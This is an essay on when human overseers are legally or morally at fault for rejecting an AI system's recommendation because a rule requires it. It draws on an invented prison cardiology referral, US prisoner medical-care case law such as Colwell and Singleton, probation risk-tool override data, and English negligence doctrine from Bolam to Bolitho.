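# When human overseers are culpable for rejecting AI recommendations in favour of rules

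## Rules, recommendations and degrees of fault

Under human oversight of artificial intelligence, a system assesses a case and recommends what to do, and a person with authority over the outcome accepts or rejects the recommendation. That person might work for a court, a welfare agency or a prison. Governments have come to rely on this arrangement as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other official documents that prescribe it. He describes their hope of combining the accuracy and consistency of algorithms with human discretion and attention to the individual.

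The roles can also swap. A model may recommend what suits an individual, based on his test results and history, and the human reviewer may reject the recommendation because a general rule forbids it. Front-line officials have long faced a similar difficulty. They must treat everyone alike by following set rules, but they must also respond to each case on its merits. Green follows the political scientist Michael Lipsky in holding that more of one means less of the other. When software makes the case-by-case judgement and a human applies the rule, it is far from obvious how much the human is at fault for following the rule.

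### An invented case

Suppose a prison health service uses a validated model, one whose predictions have been checked against real patients' outcomes. The model recommends urgently referring a prisoner to a cardiologist. An administrator makes the final decision on all outside referrals, and the service's rules prohibit them for anyone within 60 days of release. The prisoner has 40 days left to serve. She rejects the referral, and three weeks later he has a heart attack.

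The administrator is the overseer, the person with authority to accept or reject the system's recommendation. The health service, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. Any decision that departs from the recommendation is an override.

The Illinois prison system had a rule like this one in the 2000s. An inmate with hepatitis C would not be considered for further testing, biopsy or antiviral therapy unless he had at least eighteen months left on his sentence, as Ripple (2011) recounted in *Roe v. Elyea* for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. The period allowed six months for a work-up and a year for treatment, and it applied even to patients whose strain of the virus needed only 24 weeks of drugs. Willard Elyea, the medical director who introduced the rule, defended it as medically sound and as a guard against interrupted treatment,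 but he also testified that there may have been no real medical reason for it "other than to keep it simple for folks". Unlike the administrator, Elyea was a doctor and had written the rule himself, and no AI recommendation was involved.

The administrator's refusal will look much the same on file in any of three cases. She may have read the recommendation, looked at the heart tracing, and concluded that the man had a strained muscle and the model was wrong. This is a case-based override, because she departed from the recommendation on the basis of facts about this prisoner. Or she may not have disagreed with the model and refused because 40 is less than 60, which is a rule-based override. Or she may have seen the release date on the cover sheet and refused without ever opening the recommendation.

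Federal probation officers in the United States already work with a distinction close to the one between case-based and rule-based overrides. Their risk tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, uses 15 items about a person's record and circumstances to produce a score from 0 to 18 and assign one of four risk levels, which officers may override. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, distinguish policy overrides, available when the person belongs to a listed class such as sex offenders or the severely mentally ill, from discretionary overrides, made for any other reason. Officers had overridden 9 per cent of 58,524 assessments, and 68 per cent of those overrides were for policy reasons. The sex-offender overrides are the closest to the cardiology refusal because they almost always put the person in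 the highest risk level regardless of the score, although the policy permits these overrides and does not require them.

Officers in that study had filed 3,121 overrides as discretionary, but when the researchers read the written reasons, they found that 45 per cent of them were policy reasons. An overseer's own description of an override is therefore weak evidence of which kind it was. The opposite error is also possible, since an administrator who privately thinks the model is wrong may cite the 60-day rule to avoid an argument with a doctor.

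An exception route is a procedure for exempting a case from a rule because of the facts of that case. A blanket rule is one applied to every case in a class without a working exception route. The route must work in practice. Elyea testified that doctors could contact him to ask for a departure from his rule, but Ripple found no evidence that the doctors treating prisoners understood the rule to allow this.

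### What each degree of fault requires

Lawyers grade fault largely by what the person knew. The usual reference in American criminal law is the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote mainly for legislatures. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists the code's four grades from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. They are easier to explain in reverse order, starting with conduct that falls short of negligence.

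The administrator is not at fault if neither she nor a reasonable person in her job would have seen a serious risk, or if she saw one and dealt with it sensibly. Suppose she refuses the outside appointment but has the prison's own doctor examine the man that afternoon, and the doctor finds nothing. She has done nothing wrong, even if the man still has his heart attack.

Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. A person is negligent when she misses a danger she should have seen, because she did not take the care a reasonable person in her role would take. The administrator who never opened the recommendation is an example, unless she left it unopened because she strongly suspected what it contained, which courts treat much more severely. Criminal negligence is harder to establish than civil negligence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the failure to perceive the risk must be a "gross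 deviation" from reasonable care, and negligence is not enough for a conviction when a statute does not specify the required state of mind.

A person is reckless when she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation. The risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial. A surgeon who knowingly runs substantial risks every week is not reckless, because there are good reasons for running them.

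Intent here covers the top two grades of fault, in which the person either consciously aims at harm or is practically certain that it will follow. Hardly any overseer will be in this position, partly because models' advice comes as probabilities. If the cardiology model puts the chance of a heart attack within a month at 10 per cent (an invented figure), an administrator who fully believes it is still far from practically certain of harm. But 10 per cent may well be a substantial risk, and running it without good reason is enough for recklessness.

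Deliberate indifference, the American standard for an official who knows of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregards it, counts as recklessness on this scale. The Supreme Court settled which kind of recklessness it requires in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender prisoner, alleged that another inmate had beaten and raped her after officials put her in the general population of a men's penitentiary. The Court noted that civil law generally calls a person reckless if he faces a risk so obvious that he should have known of it, while criminal law generally requires that he did know. Farmer's lawyers argued for the civil meaning, but the Court chose the criminal one because the Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and an official's failure to notice a danger is not punishment.

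The Ninth Circuit's *9.31 Particular Rights—Eighth Amendment—Convicted Prisoner's Claim Re Conditions of Confinement/Medical Care*, which federal judges in the western states now give to juries, has a plainer definition: "the conscious choice to disregard the consequences of one's acts or omissions". Judges have still had trouble with the lower boundary. An Eleventh Circuit opinion on FindLaw says a panel of that court called 25 years of the court's decisions "hopelessly confused", because some required more than mere negligence and others more than gross negligence. The full court then voted to rehear the case.

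Simard-Halm (2026), in *The Unknowns of the Knowledge Requirement*, objects that the requirement ties the constitutionality of prison healthcare to what officials happen to know, so that prisoners have no guarantee of care as such. The objection has force in the cardiology case, because the prisoner's heart is in the same condition whether or not the administrator opened the file, yet opening it may be what exposes the administrator to a constitutional claim. The Court's answer was that a subjective test gives officials little incentive to stay ignorant, since a jury may infer that they knew of a risk if it was obvious. That is fairly persuasive for a violent cell block, but less so for a cardiac risk that nobody could see without reading the model's output.

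The reason for an override affects the degree of fault. The administrator who looked at the tracing and thought the model was mistaken may have been badly wrong, but she did not believe the man was in danger. The Supreme Court accepts that an official who honestly thought a risk was insubstantial, even on unsound grounds, was not deliberately indifferent to it. She is negligent at worst. Her colleague who agreed with the model and applied the rule cannot say the same. If she understood what "urgent" meant, she knew of the risk, and her fault depends on whether the 60-day rule gave her a good enough reason to take it. She is closer to recklessness than the first administrator, though she probably feels safer because she put none of her own judgement into the decision.

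The rule complicates the case against her because it made the man's medical condition irrelevant to her decision. She may have read the word "urgent" and gone on to the release date without forming any view about his heart. The Court requires that an official know the facts and also infer from them that there is a serious risk, and a person following a rule can honestly say that she never needed to make that inference. Whether she should have made it is a moral question as well as a legal one.

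### Blame, liability and giving an account

Moral blame is a judgement that a person did wrong and had enough knowledge and freedom to have done otherwise. Legal liability is a consequence a court can impose, such as damages or a sentence, and it depends on procedure and precedent as much as on conduct. Accountability, in the narrow sense used here, is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask about it. People tend to confuse the three after a disaster, but court cases show how much they can differ.

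On the evidence read in Antonio Smith's favour, as it must be before a trial, two Wisconsin prison officers kept him naked in a cell for 23 hours in late November while a vent blew in air at between 25 and 57 degrees Fahrenheit. The Seventh Circuit held that a jury could find deliberate indifference, but that the officers had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the right they violated was clearly established. The court found that this right was not, because it had never ruled on closely similar facts. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2026. Sotomayor (2026), dissenting in *Smith v. Kind* with two other justices, called the grant of immunity "clearly wrong".

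Fifteen years earlier, the same appeals court had refused that protection to Elyea. No precedent dealt directly with waiting periods for hepatitis treatment, but Ripple thought it was already clear enough that medical decisions about prisoners must take account of the particular prisoner. The first public official sued for rejecting an AI system's recommendation will probably argue that no earlier case resembles hers, and these two decisions suggest different answers about how close the resemblance has to be.

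A claim can also fail because the fault, though real, is not serious enough. An Indiana prisoner with hepatitis C died without treatment, and his daughter sued a medical official. The Seventh Circuit said the official "may have acted negligently or even committed malpractice" but found no evidence of a constitutional violation, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit sides with doctor in case involving Hepatitis C treatment*. The record did not show that the official knew the prisoner was going untreated. The judges called his death "preventable and senseless". Some claimants may be unable to seek damages at all. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Prisoner Civil Rights Suit Against Staff* (2026) reports that the justices have agreed to consider whether a former federal detainee can sue staff who, he says, ignored his request to go to hospital.

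The size of an award is also a poor guide to blame. In the Illinois case, the awards changed even though they all concerned the same rule by the same author. The jury gave each of four prisoners over $2 million. The trial judge threw out three of the awards and cut the fourth, which went to Edward Roe's estate, to $40,000, and the appeals court upheld the result, as Courthouse News reported.

People can also be liable without being to blame. The *Model Penal Code* allows for minor offences, and some offences created by other statutes, that require no culpable state of mind, and liability in tort often depends only on how a reasonable person would have behaved. Following an internal rule is not in itself a defence. The Code excuses someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong, but a 60-day limit on referrals is hardly a statement about what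 the criminal law permits.

An administrator can have a duty to give an account without having done anything wrong. Even if she studied the tracing carefully and made a defensible call, she owes her reasons to the prisoner's family or an inspector. In federal probation, a supervisor must approve every override. Cohen and colleagues add that a discretionary override also needs a comprehensive written justification, while a policy override requires only that the person belong to the listed class. This is reasonable, since whoever wrote the policy has presumably justified it already. But it means that officers explain their decisions least when they consider the person least. Under the same system in the prison, an administrator who disagreed with the model would have to write a paragraph about the heart, while one who applied the rule would write "40 days". If anyone owes a longer explanation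 for the second refusal, it is probably the author of the rule.

### Two biases that a rule-based override need not involve

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. Green describes two forms: failing to act because the system raised no alert, and following the system's wrong advice despite other evidence against it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. In experiments that Green reviews, people discounted accurate recommendations from algorithms but also relied on inaccurate ones.

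Algorithm aversion and undue deference to algorithms are both mistakes in weighing advice, and the administrator who applied the 60-day rule did not weigh anything. The rule would also have stopped the same referral if a cardiologist had written it by hand, whereas someone averse to algorithms would have treated the cardiologist's referral more favourably. If the model had recommended no referral, the administrator would have reached the same result without deferring to the model.

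A rule-based override can still make decisions less accurate. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision and found that overrides, about half of them under a policy, made the risk tool worse at predicting who would be arrested again. Of the people whose risk level was changed under the sex-offender policy, 13.6 per cent were arrested within two years, compared with 18.9 per cent of the whole sample. Closer supervision may explain some of that gap, and the policy may be concerned more with how serious a new offence would be than with how likely it is. The tool is also a simple points table, so the result does not transfer directly to a modern medical model. The officers could have trusted the tool and still produced these figures.

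Bias can still enter in other ways. A health service might have adopted its rule because its managers disliked taking advice from software, or the administrator might waive the 60-day rule for doctors she knows but enforce it against the model's recommendations. And if the referral screen shows a red "ineligible" flag because someone entered the wrong release date, and she obeys the flag with the correct date in front of her, she has shown automation bias towards the referral screen rather than the model.

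## Officials who override specialists because of a policy

A prison administrator who refuses a medical referral because of the prisoner's release date has not weighed the doctor's advice. American courts have had to decide how serious that is, because several prison systems have had policies that rule out treatment a specialist recommends. The courts' decisions are the closest precedents for overriding an AI recommendation because of a rule. None of them involved AI, so they apply to a model's advice only by analogy, and the analogy is weaker if a model's recommendation deserves less weight than a specialist's.

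### The test from *Estelle* and *Farmer*

In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Supreme Court reasoned that prisoners depend on the authorities for medical treatment, and held that deliberate indifference to their serious medical needs is cruel and unusual punishment. According to *Your Right to Adequate Medical Care*, a chapter of the Jailhouse Lawyer's Manual, a legal handbook for prisoners, the ruling covers both doctors' responses to a prisoner's needs and guards who intentionally interfere with treatment "once prescribed". An official with no medical role can therefore break the rule. The Court added that malpractice does not violate the Constitution merely because the patient is a prisoner. Gamble's own complaint about his treatment failed because medical staff had treated him seventeen times.

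*Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) added the mental element, which is recklessness as defined in criminal law. A prisoner relying on the two decisions must prove on the balance of probabilities that he had a serious medical need, that the official knew of the risk and disregarded it, and that harm resulted.

Courts define a serious medical need in slightly different ways. In the Eleventh Circuit, either a doctor must have diagnosed the condition as requiring treatment, or any layperson would recognise that it needs a doctor's attention. The condition must also pose a substantial risk of serious harm if left untreated. The Ninth Circuit asks whether neglect could cause further significant injury or needless pain. One sign of seriousness there is that a reasonable doctor or patient would think the condition worth treating. Under both definitions, a specialist's recommendation is evidence that the need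 is serious, and once the official receives it, it is also evidence of what she knew.

The full Eleventh Circuit made the knowledge requirement more exact in *Wade v. McDade* (2024). David Henegar, a Georgia prisoner with epilepsy, went four days without his seizure medication, had two seizures, and said they left him with permanent brain damage. He sued two officers and three nurses. His sister, who continued the case after he died of unrelated causes, argued that it was enough for the staff to know he was in danger because his drug was missing. The court agreed with the state that they could be liable only if they knew their own conduct was putting him in danger. A nurse who knows that a patient has missed his tablets, but believes a colleague is fetching them, would presumably lack that knowledge. The court sent the case back without deciding whether any of the five was liable.

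An official who knows of the risk is not liable if she responds reasonably, even if the harm still happens. One judge who joined the *Wade* opinion added that courts assess the response objectively, so it is not enough for an official to say she thought she had done enough. For complaints about a choice of treatment, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions quote a two-part test. The choice must have been medically unacceptable in the circumstances, and the official must have made it in conscious disregard of an excessive risk to the prisoner's health. The prisoner must also show that the choice harmed him.

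### One good eye

John Colwell was serving life without parole in Nevada when a cataract blinded his right eye. Surgeons had removed a cataract from his left eye in 2001. A prison doctor noted in 2002 that Colwell needed two working eyes for his job sewing mattresses, and sent him to an outside ophthalmologist, who concluded that surgery was warranted. The prison doctor asked three times for approval. The Utilization Review Panel, which had to approve all cataract surgery in the state's prisons, first replied that Colwell was on a waiting list and then refused twice without giving a reason. Colwell wrote in his grievances that the doctor had told him the policy was "one eye only".

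For the next five years Colwell refused his annual physical. In 2009 a prison optometrist found him eligible for surgery, and John Scott, a senior prison doctor, requested a specialist consultation but soon withdrew the request. Scott wrote that Colwell had 20/20 vision in his left eye, could qualify to drive in many states, and would suffer no damage to his right eye from leaving the cataract in place. An official answering Colwell's next grievance put the surgery in a "nonessential category, despite recommendation" from the optometrist. Bruce Bannister, the prison system's medical director, personally rejected Colwell's appeal in March 2010.

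The officials who applied the policy were mostly doctors. Burton, in *Nevada DOC's “One Eye Policy” Challenged; Summary Judgment Reversed*, described the review panel as non-medical administrators, but the Ninth Circuit had earlier found that it consisted of six physicians certified in family medicine or similar fields. None of them, including the medical director, Bannister, was an eye specialist or was treating Colwell.

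The trial judge granted the officials summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. He regarded the refusal as a difference of medical opinion. A divided Ninth Circuit panel reversed him in 2014 in *John Colwell v. Robert Bannister*. Silverman, writing for the majority, read the evidence in Colwell's favour and thought a jury could find deliberate indifference.

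Silverman held that blindness in one eye is a serious medical need because it is the loss of an organ's function. Colwell had also run his hand through a sewing machine twice, split his forehead on a concrete block and got into two fights after bumping into other prisoners. Silverman held that continued blindness was itself harm, rejecting the trial judge's finding that the delay had caused none.

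To assess the officials' state of mind, Silverman looked at why they had refused the surgery. On the evidence, they refused because Colwell could see out of his other eye. Nobody had misdiagnosed him or concluded that surgery would not help him. Silverman called a categorical denial of medically indicated surgery for such a reason "the paradigm of deliberate indifference".

Nevada's written policy, Medical Directive 106, required staff to evaluate prisoners with cataracts case by case, according to how well they could function. But Silverman relied on evidence that, in practice, staff refused surgery whenever a prisoner had one good eye. In AI oversight terms, the policy was still a blanket rule, even though its text allowed exceptions.

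Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting in *John Colwell v. Robert Bannister*, wrote that he would have arranged the operation if he were the warden and had the money. But he thought the Eighth Amendment was about the needless infliction of pain, and Colwell had none. He also went through the accidents one by one, noting that Colwell was six foot six and slept under a bunk about four and a half feet off the floor, and that he had hit the concrete block with the sighted side of his face.

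Bybee's other main objection, which matters more for overrides, was that Nevada had no blanket policy. He and Nevada's lawyers accepted that such a policy can be unconstitutional. The phrase "one good eye" appeared in neither the directive nor the official replies, and the evidence for it was hearsay. By Bybee's account, Colwell could still see with both eyes when the department operated on his left one. Other prison systems had similar criteria. The Federal Bureau of Prisons, for example, would normally approve cataract surgery only if corrected vision was worse than 20/60 in both eyes, with a stricter threshold for the second eye. Bybee considered waiting and monitoring a legitimate medical choice. He also doubted that the officials knew enough to be reckless, because Scott had ticked "yes" on a form asking whether the condition significantly affected Colwell's quality of life but had not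 explained how.

The first operation is fair evidence that the department once made individual decisions about Colwell. It is weaker evidence that the later refusals were individual decisions, because the 2010 reply was based on his good eye and did not dispute the optometrist's findings. The comparison with federal policy helps the officials argue that their conduct was not extreme by the standards of the time, but it does not help show that anyone had judged Colwell's case on its merits.

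Silverman allowed the claim against Bannister to go forward because Bannister had personally rejected the appeal knowing what the optometrist had recommended. There was no evidence that the department's former director had taken part in Colwell's care. The ruling only sent the case back for trial and left open whether the officials had qualified immunity from damages.

*Colwell* influenced what Nevada did later. The Ninth Circuit's *Joseph Mizzoni v. State of Nevada* (2015) revived another cataract claim against Bannister so that the trial court could reconsider it under *Colwell*. In 2022 the state settled with Clifford Miller, a prisoner who had been asking for nearly two decades to see an eye surgeon. Barrett reported in *Nevada Pays Over $568,000 for Denying Prisoner Cataract Surgery* that the department agreed to stop treating one good eye as a reason to exclude a prisoner from consideration.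 It may still refuse for reasons that require someone to consider the patient's eye: surgery is not medically indicated or would not help, someone has misdiagnosed the condition, or there is a genuine difference of opinion.

### "Blind adherence to a blanket policy"

*Singleton v. Gates*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 28 May 2026, concerned a prisoner's glasses. Kelvin Singleton, a California prisoner with glaucoma, takes eye drops that make him painfully sensitive to light. For years he wore prescription transitional lenses, which darken in bright light. In 2018 he broke his glasses at his prison job and soon afterwards moved to another prison, where staff repeatedly refused to replace them even though he offered to pay. By his account, they cited a statewide policy that allowed such lenses for only one eye condition, which he does not have.

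Specialists had prescribed the lenses before, and a prison ophthalmologist prescribed them again in March 2020. Singleton said that his primary care doctor, M. Nawaz, and the prison's optometrist both told him the policy prevented them from prescribing the lenses. Three more senior officials then rejected his medical grievances. He alleged that they relied on Nawaz having documented no medical indication for the lenses, and on the optometrist's note that they were not "medically indicated". If that is right, a refusal based on the policy had been recorded as a medical finding, and a reviewer who didn't know about the policy could have mistaken it for an ordinary clinical judgement.

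The majority held that "blind adherence to a blanket policy" in place of an individual medical judgement can amount to deliberate indifference. Neither Nawaz nor the optometrist had given a statement denying that policy was their only reason, so a jury would have to resolve the genuine dispute about why the defendants had refused. As in *Colwell*, the court reversed summary judgment but did not find anyone liable. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

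Judge Forrest dissented. She thought this was a plain difference of medical opinion, because both the optometrist and Michael Reynard, an ophthalmologist whom the defendants hired for the lawsuit, had concluded that Singleton did not need the lenses. In *Colwell*, no eye specialist had sided with the officials, and the parties agreed that the policy was the only reason for the refusal. She also pointed out that Singleton had received regular eye treatment throughout.

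Much of the dispute is over what the optometrist meant by "not medically indicated" in his note. Forrest read the phrase as a conclusion about Singleton's eyes. The majority thought a jury could read it as a restatement of the policy, given what Singleton said the optometrist had told him. The wording fits both readings, and neither the optometrist nor Nawaz had explained the refusal, so the majority was probably right to leave the question to a jury.

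### Disagreement and surrendered judgement

The majority in *Singleton* wrote that a jury could find the defendants had "surrendered professional judgment". A federal court in Nevada had used the same words in 2010, in a cataract case that Silverman relied on. That court asked whether officials had considered a prisoner's condition or had dismissed his complaints merely because the surgery was categorized as "not medically necessary". According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States*, a Louisiana prisoner similarly claimed that officials knew he needed cataract surgery but withheld it under a policy that deemed it "elective".

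These cases suggest asking whether someone qualified formed a view about this patient, and whether that view was the reason for the refusal. If so, the courts usually treat the case as a professional disagreement and don't intervene, even if the view seems poor. The Sixth Circuit did so in an unpublished case about Michigan's chief medical officer, who had refused a prisoner cataract surgery despite specialists' recommendations. The court regarded a direction to monitor the cataract closely as a considered medical judgement. If officials had no view of the patient, or set their view aside to follow the policy, they may have surrendered their judgement.

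But an opinion does not always protect them. In *Snow v. McDaniel* (2012), the same Nevada panel had refused for about two years to authorise a hip replacement for a prisoner on death row, although outside specialists and a treating doctor recommended it. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find the refusal medically unacceptable, because the panel's doctors were not specialists, were not treating the man, and appeared to be relying unreasonably on their own conclusions.

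Judges who ask why officials refused treatment don't have to choose between doctors, which judges do badly and are often criticised for. In *Edmo v. Corizon*, a case about a transgender prisoner in Idaho, the Ninth Circuit decided that the care the prison had chosen was medically unacceptable. According to the court staff's summary in the *Edmo Appendix* (2020), Judge O'Scannlain objected that federal judges had substituted their own medical conclusions for those of the prisoners' treating physicians. A court that asks only whether anyone made a medical judgement is less open to this criticism. It still has to find out the officials' real reason, and officials who have read *Colwell* know to record a medical one.

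### When doctors wrote the rule

A policy may itself contain a medical judgement, and then an official who follows it has not obviously surrendered anything. Florida's treatment of hepatitis C is the best example. In its U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Granting Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2017)

The trial court counted at least 7,000 infected prisoners, and perhaps as many as 20,000, in a population of about 98,000. Drugs that reached the market in 2013 cure about 95 per cent of patients, but in 2017 Florida put their price at $25,000 to $37,000 per prisoner. At the lower price, treating 7,000 people would cost $175 million.

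After three prisoners sued, the state hired Daniel Dewsnup, a doctor who had designed a similar plan for Oregon's prisons. Doctors grade liver scarring from F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis). Dewsnup proposed giving the drugs to everyone at F2 or above. Prisoners at F0 and F1 would have regular check-ups, and would get the drugs if they had an aggravating illness such as HIV or if their scarring progressed quickly. The prisoners' expert, Margaret Koziel, wanted to treat everyone, as the guidelines of two American medical societies recommend. She also testified that she really started to get "agitated" at F3, when the damage becomes irreversible.

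The trial judge ordered the state to treat all of them, finding that its only reason for making the F0 and F1 prisoners wait was cost. Writing for the Eleventh Circuit in *Carl Hoffer v. Secretary, Florida Department Corrections*, Newsom (2020) reversed the order for those prisoners. He reasoned that the state was diagnosing and monitoring them, that two qualified experts disagreed in good faith about whether they needed more, and that the prisoners had to prove the drugs were necessary. The Constitution requires "minimally adequate" care, which can fall well short of the best available.

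Florida's plan was a general rule, but it differed from Nevada's practice in that its criteria concerned the disease itself, staff kept checking whether patients still met them, and patients who got worse left the waiting group. Dewsnup noted that the department usually saw F0 and F1 prisoners for only a few years, but length of stay was a supporting reason for a delay that depended on the condition of the liver. In Illinois, the remaining sentence had been enough on its own to rule out treatment.

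Other courts may be less accepting of such plans. Midpage's *Carl Hoffer v. Secretary, Florida Department Corrections* (2020) lists a Fourth Circuit decision, *Gordon v. Schilling* (2019), under which it is inconsistent with the Eighth Amendment to withhold treatment for a chronic progressive disease until it worsens. Newsom also used the "more than gross negligence" wording that his court later abandoned in *Wade*. That change probably would not have altered the result, because he already noted that anything short of recklessness would fail.

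### An expert who agrees afterwards

The majority in *Singleton* gave little weight to the opinion of Reynard, the defence expert, because he had never examined the prisoner and gave his opinion only after the lawsuit had begun. It added that he had overlooked Singleton's consistent complaints of light sensitivity. Forrest replied that an expert can properly work from records, and that Reynard had also read the grievances and Singleton's testimony.

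The prisoner must prove that the refusal was medically unacceptable, so an opinion like Reynard's that it was acceptable can help the officials if it comes from a competent expert, even years later. But it cannot show what the officials were thinking when they refused. If they refused because of the policy, the expert's later agreement does not mean they had a medical reason at the time.

Suppose a jury believes Reynard and also that the staff simply followed the policy. The prisoner should then lose, because the care was acceptable. The staff would still have ignored his doctors' prescriptions without considering his eyes, and would have been lucky that the policy led to a defensible decision.

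### Shortages of money and staff

Officials have a better excuse when they lack resources than when they merely follow a policy. In *Peralta v. Dillard* (2014), a case about prison dental care, the full Ninth Circuit held that jurors may consider the resources available to an official. The court explained that someone who cannot provide treatment because they lack resources "can hardly be said to have intended to punish the inmate". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction limits this defence to defendants without authority over the budget, and jurors must also consider what further resources the official could reasonably have obtained. A clinic doctor with no money for outside referrals can therefore use the defence more easily than the executive who set the clinic's budget.

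Newsom went further in *Hoffer*, writing that officials may consider cost when deciding what level of care to provide, as people outside prison do. He relied on a First Circuit case in which a prisoner with severe psoriasis lost even though staff had told her that an effective drug was too expensive and had given her creams instead. Newsom wrote that a prison cannot use a lack of money to justify withholding treatment that is essential to minimally adequate care. Since he also described that minimum as "quite minimal", this limit may not protect many patients.

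A concurring judge in *Wade* attacked a separate opinion by Newsom, which the court as a whole did not adopt. To show what could happen if intention to punish became the whole test, the judge imagined a state that abolishes all spending on prisoners' medical care, purely to use the money elsewhere, and lets a man die of an untreated strep infection without anyone meaning to punish him.

Limited resources were a weaker justification for the officials in the two Ninth Circuit eye cases. The Las Vegas Review-Journal cited an estimate of about $3,230 per eye for cataract surgery in 2013, roughly an eighth of Florida's lower figure for one course of hepatitis drugs. Bybee would reply that the total cost rises quickly as prisoners age. In *Singleton*, the defendants did not raise cost, and the prisoner had offered to pay.

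Officials may also override medical advice for security reasons. In Newsom's example, they may refuse to let a prisoner with severe allergies keep an adrenaline injector in his cell, even if the request is medically sound. But under the Ninth Circuit's guidance, judges should tell jurors to defer to prison officials in a medical case only if a security policy is plausibly connected to the decision about care, and the fact that the patient is in prison is not enough by itself.

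### The cardiology referral with a human cardiologist

Suppose now that the urgent referral in the invented case came from a cardiologist who had read the prisoner's heart tracing. The administrator reads the referral, has no medical view of her own, and refuses it under the 60-day rule.

A heart condition that a cardiologist calls urgent is a serious medical need under either circuit's definition. The official's knowledge is less certain. After *Wade*, the man's lawyers would have to show she understood that her refusal put him in danger. She might say she expected him to see a cardiologist once he was free, and so did not think the refusal added much risk. The word "urgent" makes this account hard to believe, though a jury could accept it.

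Her defence on disregard is weak. Bannister could at least argue that he had made a medical judgement, but she made none and was not qualified to make one. The 60-day rule has no cardiac criteria and no monitoring, so it resembles Nevada's practice more than Florida's plan. She also did not ask anyone to waive the rule or have the prison doctor see the man. If that doctor had examined him and disagreed with the cardiologist, the case would probably have become a difference of medical opinion. Even then, under *Snow*, a court may find it unreasonable to prefer a generalist's view to a specialist's.

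The claim could still fail if the refusal did not cause the heart attack, which came three weeks later. If the cardiologist's first free appointment was a month away, the refusal may have made no difference, however little thought she gave it. Colwell could show harm more easily because each day without surgery was another day of blindness.

A better rule would improve her defence. Suppose cardiologists had written it to defer only routine referrals near release, and to require weekly nurse checks and a hospital visit for anyone with chest pain at rest. Refusing a routine referral under that rule would resemble *Hoffer*, but refusing this man's urgent one would misuse the rule, and she could not blame the cardiologists for that. A shortage of escort officers might also help her if it was why she refused and she had no control over staffing, but not if escorts were free that week and she refused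 because of the date.

The standard may also change if the man has not been convicted. People held before trial sue under the Fourteenth Amendment, and some federal circuits apply an objective standard to their claims, based on what a reasonable official would have recognised. In those circuits, the administrator probably could not avoid liability by showing that she never thought about his heart.

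## Whether an AI recommendation carries a specialist's weight

The case against the prison administrator is fairly strong if a cardiologist wrote the urgent referral. If a model wrote it, her lawyer will say that software is not a cardiologist and that nobody has a duty to obey it. Legal scholars have dealt with this argument mainly in medical negligence, where they ask whether a doctor breaches her duty of care by rejecting a model's advice. Their answers need adjusting for the administrator, because negligence is easier to prove than deliberate indifference and because the doctor they usually imagine disagrees with the model, whereas the administrator had no medical opinion.

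### *Bolam* and *Bolitho*

English courts compare a doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after staff had neither given relaxant drugs nor held the patient down. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the hospital won. Under the resulting test, as the Oxford legal scholar Amelie Berz summarises it in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. A judge cannot find the doctor negligent merely because the judge prefers a different practice.

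The House of Lords limited this protection in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital with breathing difficulties died after the doctor on call failed to come because her pager's battery was low, according to e-lawresources' *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority*. The defence admitted that her failure to attend was a breach of duty, as PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* notes, so the dispute was over causation. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that choice would have been negligent. It concluded that it would not. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that judges may reject a body of professional opinion if it has no logical basis, and that experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits for their opinion to be reasonable.

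He expected judges to do this very seldom. *Trumping Bolam* (Mulheron, 2010) cites some exceptions, one of which is close to the cardiology case. In *Mellor v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust* (2004), a cardiologist discharged a patient who had chest pain and several risk factors for heart disease, and who could not tolerate an exercise test. The patient soon had a cardiac arrest and died. The court found negligence. It held that, even if *Bolam* applied, expert support for the discharge would not have been logically sustainable, because the risks and benefits pointed "overwhelmingly" towards a further scan. In *Reynolds v North Tyneside Health Authority* (2002), because of the risk of infection, staff did not examine a pregnant woman with complications, and her baby asphyxiated during the birth. The court held that this failure did not withstand logical analysis, although avoiding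 infection is generally sensible.

Judges also treat clinical guidelines as evidence of good practice. Following one usually gives a doctor a good defence, unless the guideline is plainly flawed. If she departs from it, she has to explain why, or the court may infer negligence. Berz bases her account of AI on this last point.

### Berz's conditions for a duty to follow a model

Berz argues that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, and that a model's better average accuracy cannot create one. A duty may arise if the doctor's use of the model is lawful, a suitable body has endorsed it, the case is within its intended scope, and the doctor can interpret its output.

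Lawful use requires the patient's informed consent and regulatory approval, which in Britain means a safety marking for medical devices. This matters because if using a device would itself be negligent, nobody can be negligent for ignoring its results. The NHS lists 29 compliance steps for organisations adopting AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary.

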